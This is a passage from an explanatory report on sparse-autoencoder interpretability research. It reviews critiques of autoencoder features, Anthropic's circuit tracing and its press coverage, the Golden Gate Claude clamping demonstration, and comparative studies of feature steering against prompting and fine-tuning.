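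This test covered one task on one model and used none of Anthropic's dictionaries. Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found a slight advantage in using features to detect misuse of biology. But the wider evidence is similar to the first test's result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find the dataset flaws that autoencoders had seemed especially good at finding.

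Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues raised more basic doubts in 2026 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Anthropic's 2024 design was not among the four, but the result makes the 65% of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet much less reassuring, since an autoencoder can score that well with mostly the wrong features.

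Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These versions scored almost as well as normal ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. The constraint was sometimes mild, however. In one version each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. They conclude that the standard scores can't establish that a dictionary is sound, which is a narrower claim than that its features mean nothing.

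By October 2026 the evidence was still mixed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of autoencoders depends heavily on the task and on how strong the competing method is. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, directions computed straight from the activations scored 84.5 and those from an autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two methods acted on different layers. The reviewers think the case for autoencoders is strongest in exploratory work, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

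Lamsiyah and colleagues also explain why a useful feature need not be a faithful one, meaning one that the model itself relies on. Changing a feature can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. This weakens the argument in Anthropic's 2024 post that the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how Claude represents the world because changing them changed its behaviour. The researchers were more guarded in the abstract of a new version of the paper, issued in May 2026, where they state that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

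### The headline returns

In March 2025 Anthropic returned to how a model uses its features, a question its 2024 post had left open. Its researchers built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, which let them trace how some features activated others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model had "rabbit" active as a possible rhyme, and when the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit". Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used Texas as an intermediate step, and swapping in California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This was progress on circuits and a much firmer result than the Kobe Bryant example. But even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation,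 and some of what it showed could be an artefact of the substitute. A prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse.

In Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) described the method's limits near the end, including that it misses attention, the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter. In a similar story for Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo wrote that researchers could now see "in perfect HD" which features and circuits were active at any step. That is wrong, because the raw numbers are perfectly visible but the circuits are an approximation, as is clear from the article's own quotation from the company about the missing computation. The headline of Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box*, an article about an Anthropic tool on the site Xataka On, ends with "Until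 Now", which Scott Alexander had used as a joke in 2023.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less triumphant a month later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which his company had found "only a small fraction". He hoped for a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But he overstated the 2024 result, writing that the researchers had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure includes the dead features in the largest dictionary and is close to three times the 12 million that worked, which would be little more than 1% of a billion concepts. The Times's figure of roughly 10 million was closer.

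Joshua Batson, one of the researchers behind the circuit work, had told Kahn that "in another year or two" people would know more about how these models think than about how people do. Eleven months later, in February 2026, the New Yorker published a long report from inside the company titled "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either". The title refers to more than circuits, since the article also asks whether words like "intelligent" apply to such a system at all. But Lewis-Kraus states directly that large language models "are black boxes" and that "we don't really understand how they work".

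## What the Golden Gate Claude demonstration showed

On 23 May 2024, two days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out, Anthropic gave the public access to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that turned almost any conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. The company made it by amplifying one feature from its largest dictionary. The demonstration was online for about 24 hours.

### The bridge feature

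Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, so it isn't typical. Nearly all the text on which it fires most strongly mentions the bridge. It fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. To check the label, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well it fit about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature fired. Opus rated all the strong activations highly consistent with the label.

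Those ratings test whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. It is harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, and the researchers made only a basic check. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It also fires on pictures of the bridge.

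Another feature, in the smallest dictionary, fires on tourist attractions in general, including the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower.

### How clamping works

The researchers read the model's activations at the middle layer, **x**, and use the autoencoder to express them as features. This gives a reconstruction, **x̂**, and a leftover error, **x** − **x̂**, which the features don't capture. They then replace the bridge feature's activation, *f*, with a chosen value, *c*, add the error back unchanged, and let the later layers continue from the result. If **d** is the feature's direction, the new activations are

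$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

The team measured *c* in multiples of the highest activation it had seen for the feature, and used 10 in the bridge example. Clamping adds 10**d** on a question about cooking, where *f* is normally zero, and 9**d** on a passage where the feature is already at its maximum of 1. The feature ends up at the same level on every token, in both the user's question and the model's answer. The error is added back because the model would otherwise lose everything that the features miss.

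A setting of 10 is far outside the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside that range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, whereas they were changing only one. At around 100 times a feature's maximum activation, the model typically repeated the same token indefinitely.

When the researchers asked the unmodified model about its physical form, it answered that it was software and had no body. After they clamped the feature, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour, towers and cables.

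A prompt could get a similar answer by adding text for the model to read, and fine-tuning could do so by training the model further, which changes its weights. Clamping overwrites one quantity each time the model runs, without adding text or changing the weights. The ordinary model returns as soon as the researchers stop.

### The public version and its coverage

Anthropic gave examples of the model's expected responses in its announcement of the demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

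Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how strongly it had clamped the feature. The figure of 10 comes from the paper's example, and the public version may have used a different setting.

Simon Willison tried the model while it was available and called it "absurdly fun and weird" in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The recipe he got for chocolate-covered pretzels had the usual ingredients list and numbered steps, but the ingredients included bricks from the bridge and a gallon of seawater. One step was to fly over the bridge by helicopter to "divtain the iconic views". "Divtain" isn't a word, so the clamping had damaged the model's English as well as changing the subject. A notice on the screen warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

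VentureBeat had published its article on the day of the paper, under a headline saying that Anthropic "tricked" Claude into thinking it was the bridge, so the headline describes the researchers' experiment and not the public version. The article correctly explains that the researchers turned the feature up to 10 times its normal maximum. But "tricked" implies that someone gave the model false information, which did not happen.

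The research paper had already used the language of belief. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the model "starts to self-identify as the Golden Gate Bridge!" In another experiment, they clamped a feature for addition and wrote that the model was "tricked" into believing it had been asked to add. VentureBeat's headline used "tricked" without the paper's quotation marks.

A week after the demonstration, the New York Times podcast Hard Fork interviewed Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors. The programme, not Batson, described the bridge experiment as "a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work" in its episode listing, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024). Anthropic made a weaker claim, writing that finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand" how these models work.

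### What the bridge answers are evidence of

The experiment is good evidence that this feature influences what the model writes, and in a way that matches its label. The researchers chose the label by looking at text on which the feature fires. They then tested the label on questions where the feature is normally inactive, and the bridge appeared in the answers.

The demonstration doesn't explain the model's ordinary reasoning. When someone asks the unmodified model for a pretzel recipe, the bridge feature plays no part, and the demonstration shows nothing about the features that do. It also puts the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

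Anthropic has since studied the same concept without clamping. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. The researchers examined Claude's internal activity using the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. They concluded that Claude can activate concepts "unrelated to its outputs". Because an ordinary instruction set off this activity, it is better evidence of how the model normally works than activity produced by clamping, although copying a sentence takes little reasoning.

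The model described a pelican as having suspension cables as readily as it described itself that way. This suggests that the clamped feature was adding bridge-related words to whatever the model was describing, so the answers don't show that the model believed it was a bridge either.

Steered models also contradict themselves. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes correct themselves while the steering is still on. This happens at intermediate strengths, since weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the output incoherent.

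Anthropic later tested whether a model can notice a concept planted in its activations. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* traces the study partly to Golden Gate Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified only about 20% of 50 planted concepts, according to The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states*. In some of the successful cases, it named the concept before the concept had affected its answer. These results show that a later model had a limited ability to detect interference, but they provide little evidence about what Claude 3 Sonnet believed.

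### How precise the control is

Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". It changes the activations precisely, altering one feature by a known amount, but its effect on the model's behaviour is much less precise, as Anthropic found when it measured that effect five months later.

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's scores on two tests of general knowledge stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers cite the paper containing the Golden Gate Bridge example for their method. If both papers use the same units, the bridge feature was set to a strength of 10, twice the upper limit of that range.

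Even inside the safe range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration increased those answers by only 3.9%. The researchers point out that they label a feature by the text that activates it, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on what the model writes.

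In one of the better results, turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age-bias score by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias test. Anthropic called its findings mixed and concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. In a small side experiment, ordinary prompts did about as well as feature steering.

### Steering compared with other methods

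In the 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they "haven't rigorously evaluated" their features against other steering methods. Their rough comparison with linear probes tested steering in only seven cases. The probes' directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. But the team included only cases in which the feature had already worked, and the bridge was not among them. They also expected that the simpler probes might match or outperform the features if given more examples.

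Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They took 500 concepts from the labels of published autoencoder features and tried to make two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

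$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. A model that writes well about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615, and the autoencoder features scored 0.165. Directions computed from the difference between two sets of examples did a little better than the features, at 0.239. A direction that the researchers trained specifically for the task scored 0.543, so steering along a single direction can't be the only reason the features scored so low.

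Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were partly to blame. An automatic system wrote the labels and tended to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. If a feature labelled "bridges" responds to something else, steering with it will fail however well the method works. The main test also added a fixed amount of each feature instead of clamping it, though clamping did no better when the team tried it.

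In November 2025, *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) imitated the bridge experiment more closely, trying to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. The range of usable steering strengths was narrow and depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but when asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas featured the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

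The best setting was about twice the feature's observed maximum, far below the 10 times that Anthropic used, and Louapre couldn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that a multiple of a feature's own maximum is a poor measure of steering strength. In Llama, twice the maximum was already about half the size of the layer's typical activation. On 400 test instructions, the steered model scored 0.44 on the AxBench scale, compared with 1.67 for the same model with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Clamping the feature produced more answers that mentioned the tower than adding it did, without making them less fluent. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once barely helped.

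The most favourable result for the features is from May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had used badly labelled features. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones fired on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the best 50 matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each match. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When they instead used 100 random features with their old labels, the scores were roughly as poor as those Wu and colleagues had reported.

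This makes Golden Gate Claude easier to reconcile with AxBench, because researchers had also picked out and checked the bridge feature. But the new scores are for the best matches, and most features in a dictionary would do worse. Prompting still did better, though Jørgensen and Hansen note that developers train these models to follow prompts. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than as a research tool for checking that a feature's label is right.
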